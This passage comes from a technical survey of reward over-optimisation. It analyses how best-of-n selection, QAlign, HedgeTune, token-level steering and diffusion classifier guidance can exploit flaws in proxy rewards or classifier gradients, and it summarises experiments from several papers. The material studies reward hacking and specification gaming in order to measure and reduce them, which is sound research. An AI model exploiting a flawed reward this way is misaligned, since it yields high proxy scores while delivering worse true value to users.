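with both gains in standard deviations. The guarantee is cautious, because it allows for the worst true reward that has the stated correlation. In the Gaussian example c is 0.5. At β = 1 the proxy rises by two standard deviations and the formula guarantees only that true value won't fall by more than about 5, when in fact it rises by 1. At β = 5, where the model moves just 0.08 nats from the original, Liu and colleagues' formula promises a true gain of 0.1, half of the actual 0.2.

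## Choosing or sampling a language model's answers at run time

Developers can also steer a language model without changing its weights by drawing many answers to each prompt and using a reward model to help choose which one the user sees. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest reward, while other methods sample from a distribution tilted towards higher rewards, with a fixed temperature. Both approaches can use the same model, reward and computing budget, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether sampling leads to less specification gaming than maximising.

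### Best-of-n

In the three-answer example, the exploit makes up 0.1% of the original model's answers and has the highest proxy score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws (n) | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 75.7% | 23.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
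| 16 | 98.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 77.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 35.9% | 0% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 4,096 | 1.7% | 0% | 98.3% | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The average true value peaks at n = 14 draws and falls below the original model's at about 330, while the proxy score keeps rising. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the reward model probably overrates the answer it scores highest.

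At small n, best-of-n does better in this example than any tilted distribution. Best-of-16 has an average true value of 4.9, whereas the tilted distribution reaches at most about 4.0 at any temperature. Tilting raises the exploit's probability for all five of its extra points, but best-of-n would behave the same if the exploit scored 5.1.

Increasing n makes the draws more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include an exploit. With a fixed-temperature sampler, by contrast, more computation only brings the results closer to the same target. At β = 2, the exploit's share settles at 2.1%, whether the sampler makes a thousand draws or a million.

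Best-of-n behaves roughly like a tilted distribution whose temperature keeps falling as n grows. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For large n, the highest of n scores lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, while tilting raises the average score by σ²/β. The two are equal when

β = σ / √(2 log n)

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive a version of this formula with a correction for moderate n. With σ = 1, it gives a temperature of 0.62 at 16 draws, 0.32 at 1,024 and 0.21 at a million. They acknowledge that the derivation needs strong assumptions, including that the scores follow a mixture of normal distributions. The three-answer example breaks that assumption, and no single temperature fits the example. At n = 16, a temperature of 3.2 reproduces the odds between the exploit and the good answer, but reproducing the odds between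 the good and mediocre answers requires a temperature of 0.3.

### Sampling from a fixed target with QAlign

Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, keeps the temperature fixed and uses MCMC to sample from the tilted distribution. It starts with an ordinary answer from the model. It then picks a random position in that answer, keeps everything before it and has the model write a new ending. The reward model scores the result, and the program accepts the new answer with probability

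min{ 1, exp( (r_new − r_old) / β ) × L_old / L_new }

where L is the length of an answer in tokens. After a rejection, the old answer stays and counts again. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

The formula contains no probabilities from the language model because they cancel. Under the target, the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's is their ratio under the original model, multiplied by the effect of the reward. The model also proposes the two endings in that ratio, so the acceptance rule divides by it. This leaves only the reward difference and a length ratio, which comes from choosing the position at random. Developers can therefore use QAlign to steer a model they can reach only through a company's interface, provided the interface lets them continue a partial answer.

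With β = 0.5 and answers of equal length, QAlign always accepts a higher-scoring answer. It accepts 37% of answers that score half a point lower and 2% of those that score two points lower.

QAlign chooses one answer from the chain by voting. It returns the most common final answer when the question has a definite one, and for open-ended tasks it returns the text that overlaps most, on average, with the others.

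Voting can remove an exploit that the tilted distribution still contains. In the three-answer example, a vote among the original model's answers returns the mediocre one. Sampling from the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives the exploit 27% of the time, but the good answer is the most common, so a vote over enough samples returns it. The vote also returns the good answer at any other temperature between about 0.88 and 2.36. Below 0.88, the exploit is the most common answer, so the vote returns the exploit.

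### How much of QAlign's advantage comes from the vote

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on TÜLU 3, a family of openly released language models. They used an 8-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions but not on preference data, and a reward model trained on the family's preference data. Two of the five tests covered mathematics, and the others covered general knowledge, misleading questions and instruction-following. With each method, they drew 1,024 answers to every question.

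| Method | Uses the reward | Votes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | No | 53.5% |
| Weighted vote | Yes | Yes | 59.2% |
| Plain vote | No | Yes | 62.3% |
| QAlign | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| Plain vote with the preference-tuned model | Only in training | Yes | 65.6% |

QAlign beat best-of-n by 13.6 points, but the two methods differ in voting as well as sampling. Plain voting, which ignores the reward, beat best-of-n by 8.8 points, so voting could explain most of the gap. The 4.8 points between QAlign and plain voting are a better estimate of what the reward and the chain add. A cleaner test of sampling against maximising would compare best-of-n with a single answer drawn from the chain.

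The weighted vote draws independent answers and weights each vote by exp(r/β), so with unlimited draws it would agree with QAlign. The 7.9-point gap between their average scores must therefore come from how well each method approximates the target. Much of the gap comes from the instruction-following test, where the weighted vote scored 49.5% and QAlign 75.4%. Without that test, plain voting averages 59.7%, weighted voting 61.6% and QAlign about 65%, so the reward helps even with independent draws.

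QAlign's lead over the preference-tuned model is less impressive. It comes mostly from the misleading questions, where QAlign scored 51.5% against 45.4%. The preference-tuned model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests.

In another experiment, Faria and Smith used a reward model trained for school mathematics and drew up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign at first, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign kept improving. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable and QAlign only matched plain voting, so the reward model brought no visible benefit or harm.

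The quality of a fixed target also depends on its temperature, β. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, which ensures that it moves freely but doesn't measure how far the reward can be trusted. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, a chain that proposed a completely new answer each time would take about a thousand proposals to find the exploit and then about 70,000 to leave it. In that case, extra computation would make QAlign worse, as it does with best-of-n.

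### The limits of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering. Their bound depends on two quantities. One is ε, the typical size of the proxy's errors on the original model's answers (the root of the mean squared error). The other is coverage, C, which is the average ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the original model, taken over the better policy's answers. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

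R C log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the better policy's. The second term grows because the draws are also more likely to include rare answers where the proxy may be badly wrong.

With the best choice of n, best-of-n is guaranteed a shortfall at most proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best guarantee any method could offer is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these limits are 0.01 and 0.001 before multiplying by other factors. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-n does this badly at every n, so the gap isn't just a weakness of the proof. The gap closes if no answer is vastly more likely under the better policy than under the original model.

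Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The target distribution becomes

p(x) × max{ 0, (r(x) − λ) / β }

where λ is chosen to make the probabilities total one. An answer's weight now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, instead of exponentially. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of draws. It then goes through answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. For any fixed β, there is a guaranteed level of performance that holds however large n becomes.

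In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, this distribution gives the good answer 98.7% of the time and the exploit 1.3% of the time, for an average true value of 4.9. The exponential tilt at β = 0.5 gives the exploit 98.6% of the time. The two temperatures aren't directly comparable, but no temperature would raise the exponential tilt's average true value above 4.0. This agrees with an earlier result, cited by Huang and colleagues, that a KL-penalised target can miss the best possible guarantee whatever the value of β. The linear weights also take fewer draws to sample. Sampling from the exponential tilt by accepting and rejecting complete answers can take about exp(R/β) draws, which is 485 million for R = 10 and β = 0.5. The linear version needs a number of draws proportional to R/β, which is 20 in this case.

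The experiments are less decisive than the theory. Huang and colleagues gave both methods 8,192 sampled answers per question. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because they selected its best β but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that marking answers only as right or wrong hid the pessimistic method's advantage, because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

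Adam Block, one of the researchers on that paper, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that the average true reward is often the wrong measure, because reward models learn from comparisons and the numerical size of a reward may mean little. They instead use the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the original model. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. Best-of-n still over-optimises if n is too large, but the new variant's performance provably doesn't decay as n grows.

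The win rate counts an answer that is slightly worse than the alternative and one that is disastrous as the same loss. If rare disasters are the main concern, the average true reward is more relevant, provided someone can measure it.

### Calibrating against true scores

Huang and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to tell where over-optimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to measure that point, at least on average. It needs one sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

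HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If v(u) is the true value of answers at rank u, the average true value under best-of-n is

∫ v(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

and HedgeTune looks for the n at which the derivative of this average is zero. In the three-answer example it would choose 14. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). There the right temperature is the one at which the true value and the proxy score of the selected answers have zero covariance. Below that temperature, further increases in the proxy lower the true value.

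Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that the average true value changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. They present this as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem also allows the true value to improve steadily.

Even this claim is too strong as stated, for any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer's true value is 1 if its proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true value rises from 0.40 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45 and passes 0.99 by n = 5,000. The average changes direction twice, so an algorithm that looks for a single turning point could stop at the wrong one. The claim holds for best-of-n when true value has a single peak along the proxy's ranking, which may be a reasonable description of many reward models.

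In a synthetic experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores for the top-ranked answers only. When this affected 5% of the answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onward. They also trained small reward models on noisy labels from a larger one. Tuning n or the temperature kept true reward from declining, and when a proxy consistently opposed the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy.

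The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and returns the highest-scoring one. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the results are almost indistinguishable from a tilted distribution. At equal average reward, their KL divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007 nats. A procedure that always picks the maximum can therefore approximately sample from the tilted distribution. Best-of-Poisson also over-optimises when the average number of draws becomes too large, so how strongly a procedure favours high scores matters more than whether it maximises or samples.

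Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate the original model's influence as well as the reward's. For one model and one reward, their target is proportional to

p(x)^a × exp( w r(x) )

where the weight w is 1/β in the notation used so far. (SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", since the method can combine several models and rewards.) Setting a = 1 gives the usual tilted distribution, a = 0 removes the reference, and a larger a favours answers that the model already considers likely. An optimiser adjusts both weights to maximise the true score on a small calibration set.

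The weight on the reward can be negative, which is useful if a reward is reliably wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. They paired a vision-language model that was right 63.4% of the time with artificial rewards of varying accuracy, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. When a reward scored the correct option highest less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, a high score was evidence against an option. A negative weight then raised accuracy, while a version restricted to positive weights could only ignore the reward.

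In a second test, Wang and colleagues combined the judgements of four small language models to choose among up to 200 solutions to GSM8K problems. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the solutions, accuracy averaged 43.7% for single solutions, 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n, 60.1% for sampling with calibrated weights and 62.8% for always taking the solution with the highest calibrated score. Taking the highest-scoring solution also beat sampling when each of the other three models wrote the solutions. In this test, a better objective made maximising work better than sampling. When the strongest of the four models wrote the solutions, though, best-of-n was slightly more accurate than both calibrated methods.

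Calibration can correct only the errors that appear in the calibration data. A calibration set with 200 answers to each of 200 questions would have only about a 4% chance of containing an exploit that the model produces once in a million answers.

A robotics experiment suggests that these remedies are fairly fragile. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A simulator with deliberate errors then scored the proposals for progress and safety. Across 60 tasks, raising the number of proposals from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. In one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75.

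Soft best-of-n raised safe completion across all tasks by about four percentage points for two kinds of simulator error and by about one for a third. Calibrated weights reversed the decline in the human-safety tasks but made results worse overall for one kind of error. Khattar and colleagues also tried treating safety as a constraint by discarding every proposal the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe actions that got through still rose, from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

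### Steering one token at a time

Best-of-n and QAlign score only complete answers. A system that can judge partial answers can steer the model's choice of each token, which may save a lot of computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this kind of steering goes wrong.

The ideal guide is the value function V. For a partial answer s, V(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the original model might complete it. The system then chooses the next token t with probability proportional to

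p(t | s) × V(s followed by t)

If V is exact, the complete answers follow the tilted distribution. In practice, developers have to train a network to estimate V from sample completions, and the network's errors can accumulate.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where the goal is to avoid c. A correct sampler would use a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate of V is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and otherwise correct. The system then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every step, so the bias accumulates. Over 100 letters, the expected number of a's is about half a standard deviation too high, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters it is nearly five standard deviations too high, so hardly any of the strings look typical of the target distribution.

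In another of their examples, the estimate is accurate but arrives one token late, so it gives no information about the current choice, and the output is the same as with no steering. The late estimate does show whether the previous token was a mistake, but a system that never revises earlier tokens can't use that information.

The proposed remedy, an algorithm called VGB, lets the system delete tokens. At each step, VGB stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token t, with the same weight as before, or deletes the latest token, with weight V(s). This produces a random walk among partial answers.

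The walk corrects errors in V by balancing forward and backward moves. Each link between a partial answer and a one-token extension has a weight equal to the extension's probability under the original model times its estimated value. At each step, VGB chooses among the links at its current position with probability proportional to their weights. In the long run, the time it spends at each position is proportional to the total weight of the links at that position. A complete answer has only one link, and if the final score is exact, that link's weight is p(x) exp(r(x)/β). Complete answers therefore appear in the proportions of the tilted distribution, even if the estimates for partial answers are wrong.

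The estimates still affect how long this takes. If they are always within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps needed grows roughly as the square of the answer's length. The walk may also stop at an incomplete answer, and then the algorithm has to run again. For estimates that are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB gives most typical answers from the target a reasonable chance of appearing.

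In experiments with trained value functions, VGB stayed closer to the target than forward-only steering did in the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in matching the correct distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for forward-only steering. The two methods were about equal on the types of data in the test cases and on variety. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly require more computation.

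Backtracking corrects errors in predicting the final score, but not errors in the score itself. If the final score came from a reward model that overrated an exploit, VGB would still sample the exploit with the probability that the tilted distribution assigns to it.

Capping the reward is one way to limit the damage it can do. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS, a method that adds a reward when choosing each token. When the reward was weighted heavily, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40% of the answers to be at least as good as the comparison answers. Tightly capping each token's reward prevented this decline in judged quality.

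### Weights, selection and prompts

Fine-tuning, run-time selection and rewriting the prompt can all lead to a higher score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three. In one case from a production system, an automatic change to a prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. A prompt change is easy to read and undo, but a flaw in it can affect every later input.

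Wahi's paper includes an exact calculation with five possible outputs, but no new experiments on language models. The average true reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates two outputs that are rare under the original model. As optimisation increases, true reward under the tilted distribution rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Under best-of-n, it rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. A restricted family of distributions, used to represent prompt changes, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the worst exploit.

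The other proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. True reward therefore falls from the start under both the tilted distribution and best-of-n, and ends at 0.04 under the restricted family. Limiting how far a system can move gives little protection against an exploit that is already common. The stand-in for prompts is a simple formula, so these figures don't show how safe real prompt optimisation is. They do support Wahi's conclusion that no route is always safer than the others, because the result depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges.

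Wahi also gives a bound for all three routes. If the proxy's error lies within a range of width M, then moving d nats of KL divergence from the original model can increase the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-n, d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit reaches 2 nats at about 19 draws, where the bound equals M and no longer rules anything out. So the slow growth of the divergence doesn't guarantee a small increase in error when n is in the thousands.

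The route still matters in practice because it affects which exploits a system can find. Best-of-n can return only answers that the original model produces. If an exploit occurs once in a million answers, it takes about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing it, and the search starts over with the next prompt. Fine-tuning can find an exploit once and reinforce it, making it more common in later rounds. QAlign falls between the two. If an exploit needs two unlikely steps and the first already raises the reward, the chain can keep that step while it searches for the second, which independent draws cannot do.

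## Steering image generation with a classifier

Best-of-n and QAlign use only the value of a score. Image generators build a picture through many small changes to its pixels, so developers can also use the score's gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Guidance adds this gradient at each step, steering one image as it forms instead of choosing among finished ones. However, it relies on the gradient, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

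### How diffusion models generate images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Developers make its training examples by mixing a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

The step number t sets the amount of noise. As t increases, α_t falls from close to 1, where the image is almost clean, to close to 0, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image and t. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise each time.

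The network's prediction has a direct interpretation as the slope of an energy. If p_t(x) is the probability density of noisy images at step t, define E_t(x) = −log p_t(x). For a network that predicts the noise as well as possible,

predicted noise / √(1 − α_t) = ∇E_t(x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Removing predicted noise therefore moves the image downhill, towards images that are more probable at that noise level. The generator never has to compute the energy itself or the normalising sum Z.

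### Adding the classifier's gradient

Suppose that a user wants a picture of a corgi from a generator that learned from unlabelled photographs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given the label y is proportional to p(x) p(y|x). The generator supplies the first factor. A classifier supplies the second, which is the probability that x belongs to class y. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

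∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each step, their generator gives a normal distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean, and the program draws the next image from

N( μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y|x_t), Σ )

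The guidance scale s sets how strongly the classifier steers generation. Because the classifier has to classify unfinished images that still contain noise, Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on images with the same kinds of noise.

In the terms used for language models, guidance aims at a tilted distribution with log p(y|x) as the reward and a temperature β of 1/s. The combined energy is

E(x) = −log p(x) − s log p(y|x)

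### What the guidance scale does

At a scale of 1, the classifier gave finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but Dhariwal and Nichol could see that the images didn't match it. When they raised the scale to 10, the generator produced recognisable corgis and the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100%.

Image quality improved as well. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated and real images using features from the Inception classifier, and a lower value means they are more alike. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 reduced the FID from 33.0 to 12.0. The images also became less varied, as recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. With a generator that had already learned from labelled images, a scale of 1 gave a better FID than a scale of 10 (4.6 against 9.1).

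A toy calculation shows why a stronger pull can help at first. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the generator's images is a corgi. The classifier gives corgis a probability of 90% and other ordinary images 1%. One image in a million is an exploit with no corgi in it, which the classifier accepts with complete confidence. The tilted distribution then contains:

| Guidance scale | Corgis | Other ordinary images | Exploits |
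|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

At a scale of 1, the classifier's small errors on a huge number of ordinary images outweigh the few corgis. At a scale of 100, exploits dominate because a corgi's classifier probability of 0.9, raised to the 100th power, is tiny. Exploits gain little at scales in between, because no image can have a probability above 100%. At a scale of 10, the classifier multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to a corgi by less than three, while the generator divides them by 1,000. If guidance really sampled from the tilted distribution, a good generator would protect strongly against exploits at moderate scales.

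Dhariwal and Nichol justified scales s above 1 by saying that s∇ log p(y|x) is the gradient of the log of a classifier distribution proportional to p(y|x)^s. In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) proved that this is wrong in general for scales other than 1, because no single constant makes the label probabilities sum to one for every image. For example, if a classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for one image and 0.9 and 0.1 for another, the squared probabilities sum to 0.5 and 0.82, so each image needs a different constant.

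The proof concerns probabilities over labels. For a fixed label, p(x) p(y|x)^s can still be rescaled into a valid distribution over images, as in the table, but ordinary guidance doesn't sample from that distribution.

### Why adding gradients isn't enough

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the correct procedure would first combine the energies of clean images and then work out how noise changes the result. Guidance instead combines energies that already include the noise, which usually gives a different landscape at every step except the last.

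In a one-dimensional example of this error, two generators have both learned the standard normal distribution, with energy x²/2. Their energies sum to x², the energy of a normal distribution with variance 1/2. Mixing in noise by the formula above leaves a standard normal unchanged, so each generator's gradient is x at every noise level and the sum is always 2x. The correct gradient for the noisy version of the product of the two distributions is x/(1 − α_t/2), which is close to x when sampling starts and reaches 2x only when no noise remains. The summed gradient is therefore too steep during sampling and draws samples too close to zero. Even with unlimited small steps, the samples have a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

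The same error affects any guidance scale other than 1. Du and colleagues correct it with MCMC, taking several steps with the combined gradient at each noise level so that the image settles into that level's distribution before the noise decreases. The intermediate distributions are still not noisy versions of the target, but this no longer matters because the last one is the target.

They tested the method on pictures of cubes. Their generator had learned to place one cube at a requested position, and they added its energies for up to five positions to request them all at once. A separate classifier checked the results. With five cubes, ordinary sampling put all of them in the right places 57% of the time, compared with 73% for the best MCMC method.

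They also guided an ImageNet generator with a noise-trained classifier at a scale of 1. Classifier accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary sampling and 94.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that gives each proposal momentum so that it can travel further. At a scale of 1, Bayes' rule makes adding the gradients correct at every noise level if both networks are exact. The poor initial result therefore presumably reflects errors in the networks, which the extra Monte Carlo steps helped to overcome. FID improved much less than accuracy, from 33.6 to 30.5. Higher classifier accuracy doesn't show whether the images are better or merely contain patterns that classifiers associate with the class.

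An explicit energy helped less than changing the sampler did. Most diffusion networks output only a gradient, which is enough for approximate MCMC. Du and colleagues also trained networks to output an energy, which lets the sampler compare two images and reject bad proposals. Approximate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.9% without an explicit energy and 90.8% with one, and the rejection step added another 3.8 points.

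Explicit energies also allow other combinations. Adding energies works like "and" and subtracting one works like "not", but "or" requires mixing probabilities, which can't be done with gradients alone. Using all three, Du and colleagues could specify, for example, a horse on either a beach or a grass plain, without sun. However, MCMC can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and explicit energies double the memory and computation. The method also fails when the distributions don't overlap.

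### Accurate classifiers with unreliable gradients

Even a perfect sampler would still depend on the classifier. A classifier is trained to label its training images correctly, and that objective doesn't directly constrain how its output changes between those images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

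Suppose that a single number x describes an image. The classifier's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "corgi" and the probability of everything else. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) to the log-odds changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so accuracy hardly changes. But the slope of the log-odds changes by up to 10, which can easily reverse the direction in which guidance moves the image.

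Chao and colleagues trained a classifier on points in two interlocking crescents, for which they could calculate the true gradients. During ordinary training, the classification loss fell but the error in the classifier's gradients grew. They then added a term to the loss that trains the gradients to be correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered the FID from 4.1 to 2.3. Increasing the guidance scale of the ordinary classifier raised the FID to 12.5.

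Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that guidance resembles an adversarial attack. An attacker follows a classifier's gradient to find small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier mislabel it. Guidance follows the same kind of gradient, and *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's contribution the "adversarial gradient". Ho and Salimans also raise the possibility that guidance improves FID because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one FID uses.

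Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Their generated images of corgis support this, since people could recognise the dogs. But at a scale of 1, the classifier gave images a 50% probability of belonging to a class they visibly didn't match, so its confidence was a poor guide to their content.

### Guidance without a classifier

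Ho and Salimans's alternative removes the classifier. They train one diffusion network both with and without labels, by hiding the label from it at random. (Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked better than 50%.) At each generation step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the label c and once without, and the program uses

(1 + w) ε(x, c) − w ε(x)

in place of the usual prediction. With w = 0, this is ordinary generation from a label. A positive w exaggerates the difference that the label makes, moving the image towards what is typical of corgis and away from what is typical of images in general.

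The formula comes from Bayes' rule, because p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to the probability that a classifier would give the label c. But the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier or energy function, because the network's design doesn't force its outputs to be gradients of a single function. The method therefore improves images without an energy function in the strict sense.

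Guidance also causes problems when it is too strong. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 steps, FID improved from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at a guidance strength of w = 0.3, then worsened to 7.9 at w = 1 and 21.5 at w = 4. The Inception score, which is high when the Inception network classifies each image with high confidence and the images cover many classes, kept rising, from 82 to 421. Strongly guided images had saturated colours and were less varied.

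These results look like over-optimisation, although FID is only another proxy. They also partly answer Ho and Salimans's question about adversarial attacks. Both measures can improve without classifier gradients, so the gains from classifier guidance need not have come from fooling the Inception network. Guidance that is too strong would narrow the range of images even with an exact classifier, just as maximising a flawless reward does. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety could matter most for kinds of images already rare in the data.

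### Classifiers trained to resist attack

If bad gradients are the problem, a classifier with better gradients should produce better images. Kawar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to withstand adversarial attacks. For each noisy training image, they used the classifier's gradient to search for a small change that would fool it, stopping as soon as they found one. They then trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. Erratic gradients would make the classifier easier to fool, so they now raise its training loss.

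The comparison used Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional generator and classifier design, with the best guidance scale for each classifier, which was 0.5 for the original and 1 for the robust one.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. The gain in FID is small, and some variety was lost, so the human comparison is more informative. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images from the same labels and random seeds and asked people which image was more realistic and closer to the label. Among raters who had a preference, a majority chose the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The difference is smaller when individual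 answers are counted, with 40.4% favouring the robust classifier, 32.4% favouring the ordinary one, and the rest reporting no difference.

This is fairly good evidence that better gradients produce better images, because the generator was the same in both cases. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from gaming. The question combined realism with matching the label, and the ordinary classifier had also trained on noisy images, which already makes gradients more reliable.

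### Classifiers that have never seen noise

Developers would like to guide generators with the many existing networks trained on clean images. A common method uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image from the noisy one, by subtracting all the predicted noise at once. It then applies the existing network to that estimate.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, show why guidance from a network trained only on clean images is more vulnerable to adversarial gradients. Averaging a function over random noise limits how steep it can be. In the ripple example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 shrinks the ripple by a factor of e⁵⁰. Training on noisy images has a similar effect, but a network trained only on clean images can keep its ripples.

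Shen and colleagues compared a noise-trained classifier with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images. They started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradients for 1,000 steps, with no generator involved. The noise-trained classifier produced shapes that resembled the requested birds, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. Specification gaming can also occur in a system that explicitly minimises an energy. When they used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", the loss could fall to a low level even when guidance had failed.

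To reduce adversarial gradients, Shen and colleagues randomly shift, resize, recolour or partly cover the estimated image and average the gradients over several such versions. This reduces the influence of patterns that fool the network only in one exact position. They also adapt the size of each guidance step. In a test with text prompts, they guided generation with one version of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. They scored the results with a larger version to reduce the risk of giving adversarial images high scores. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. The two versions of CLIP may share some weaknesses, though. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

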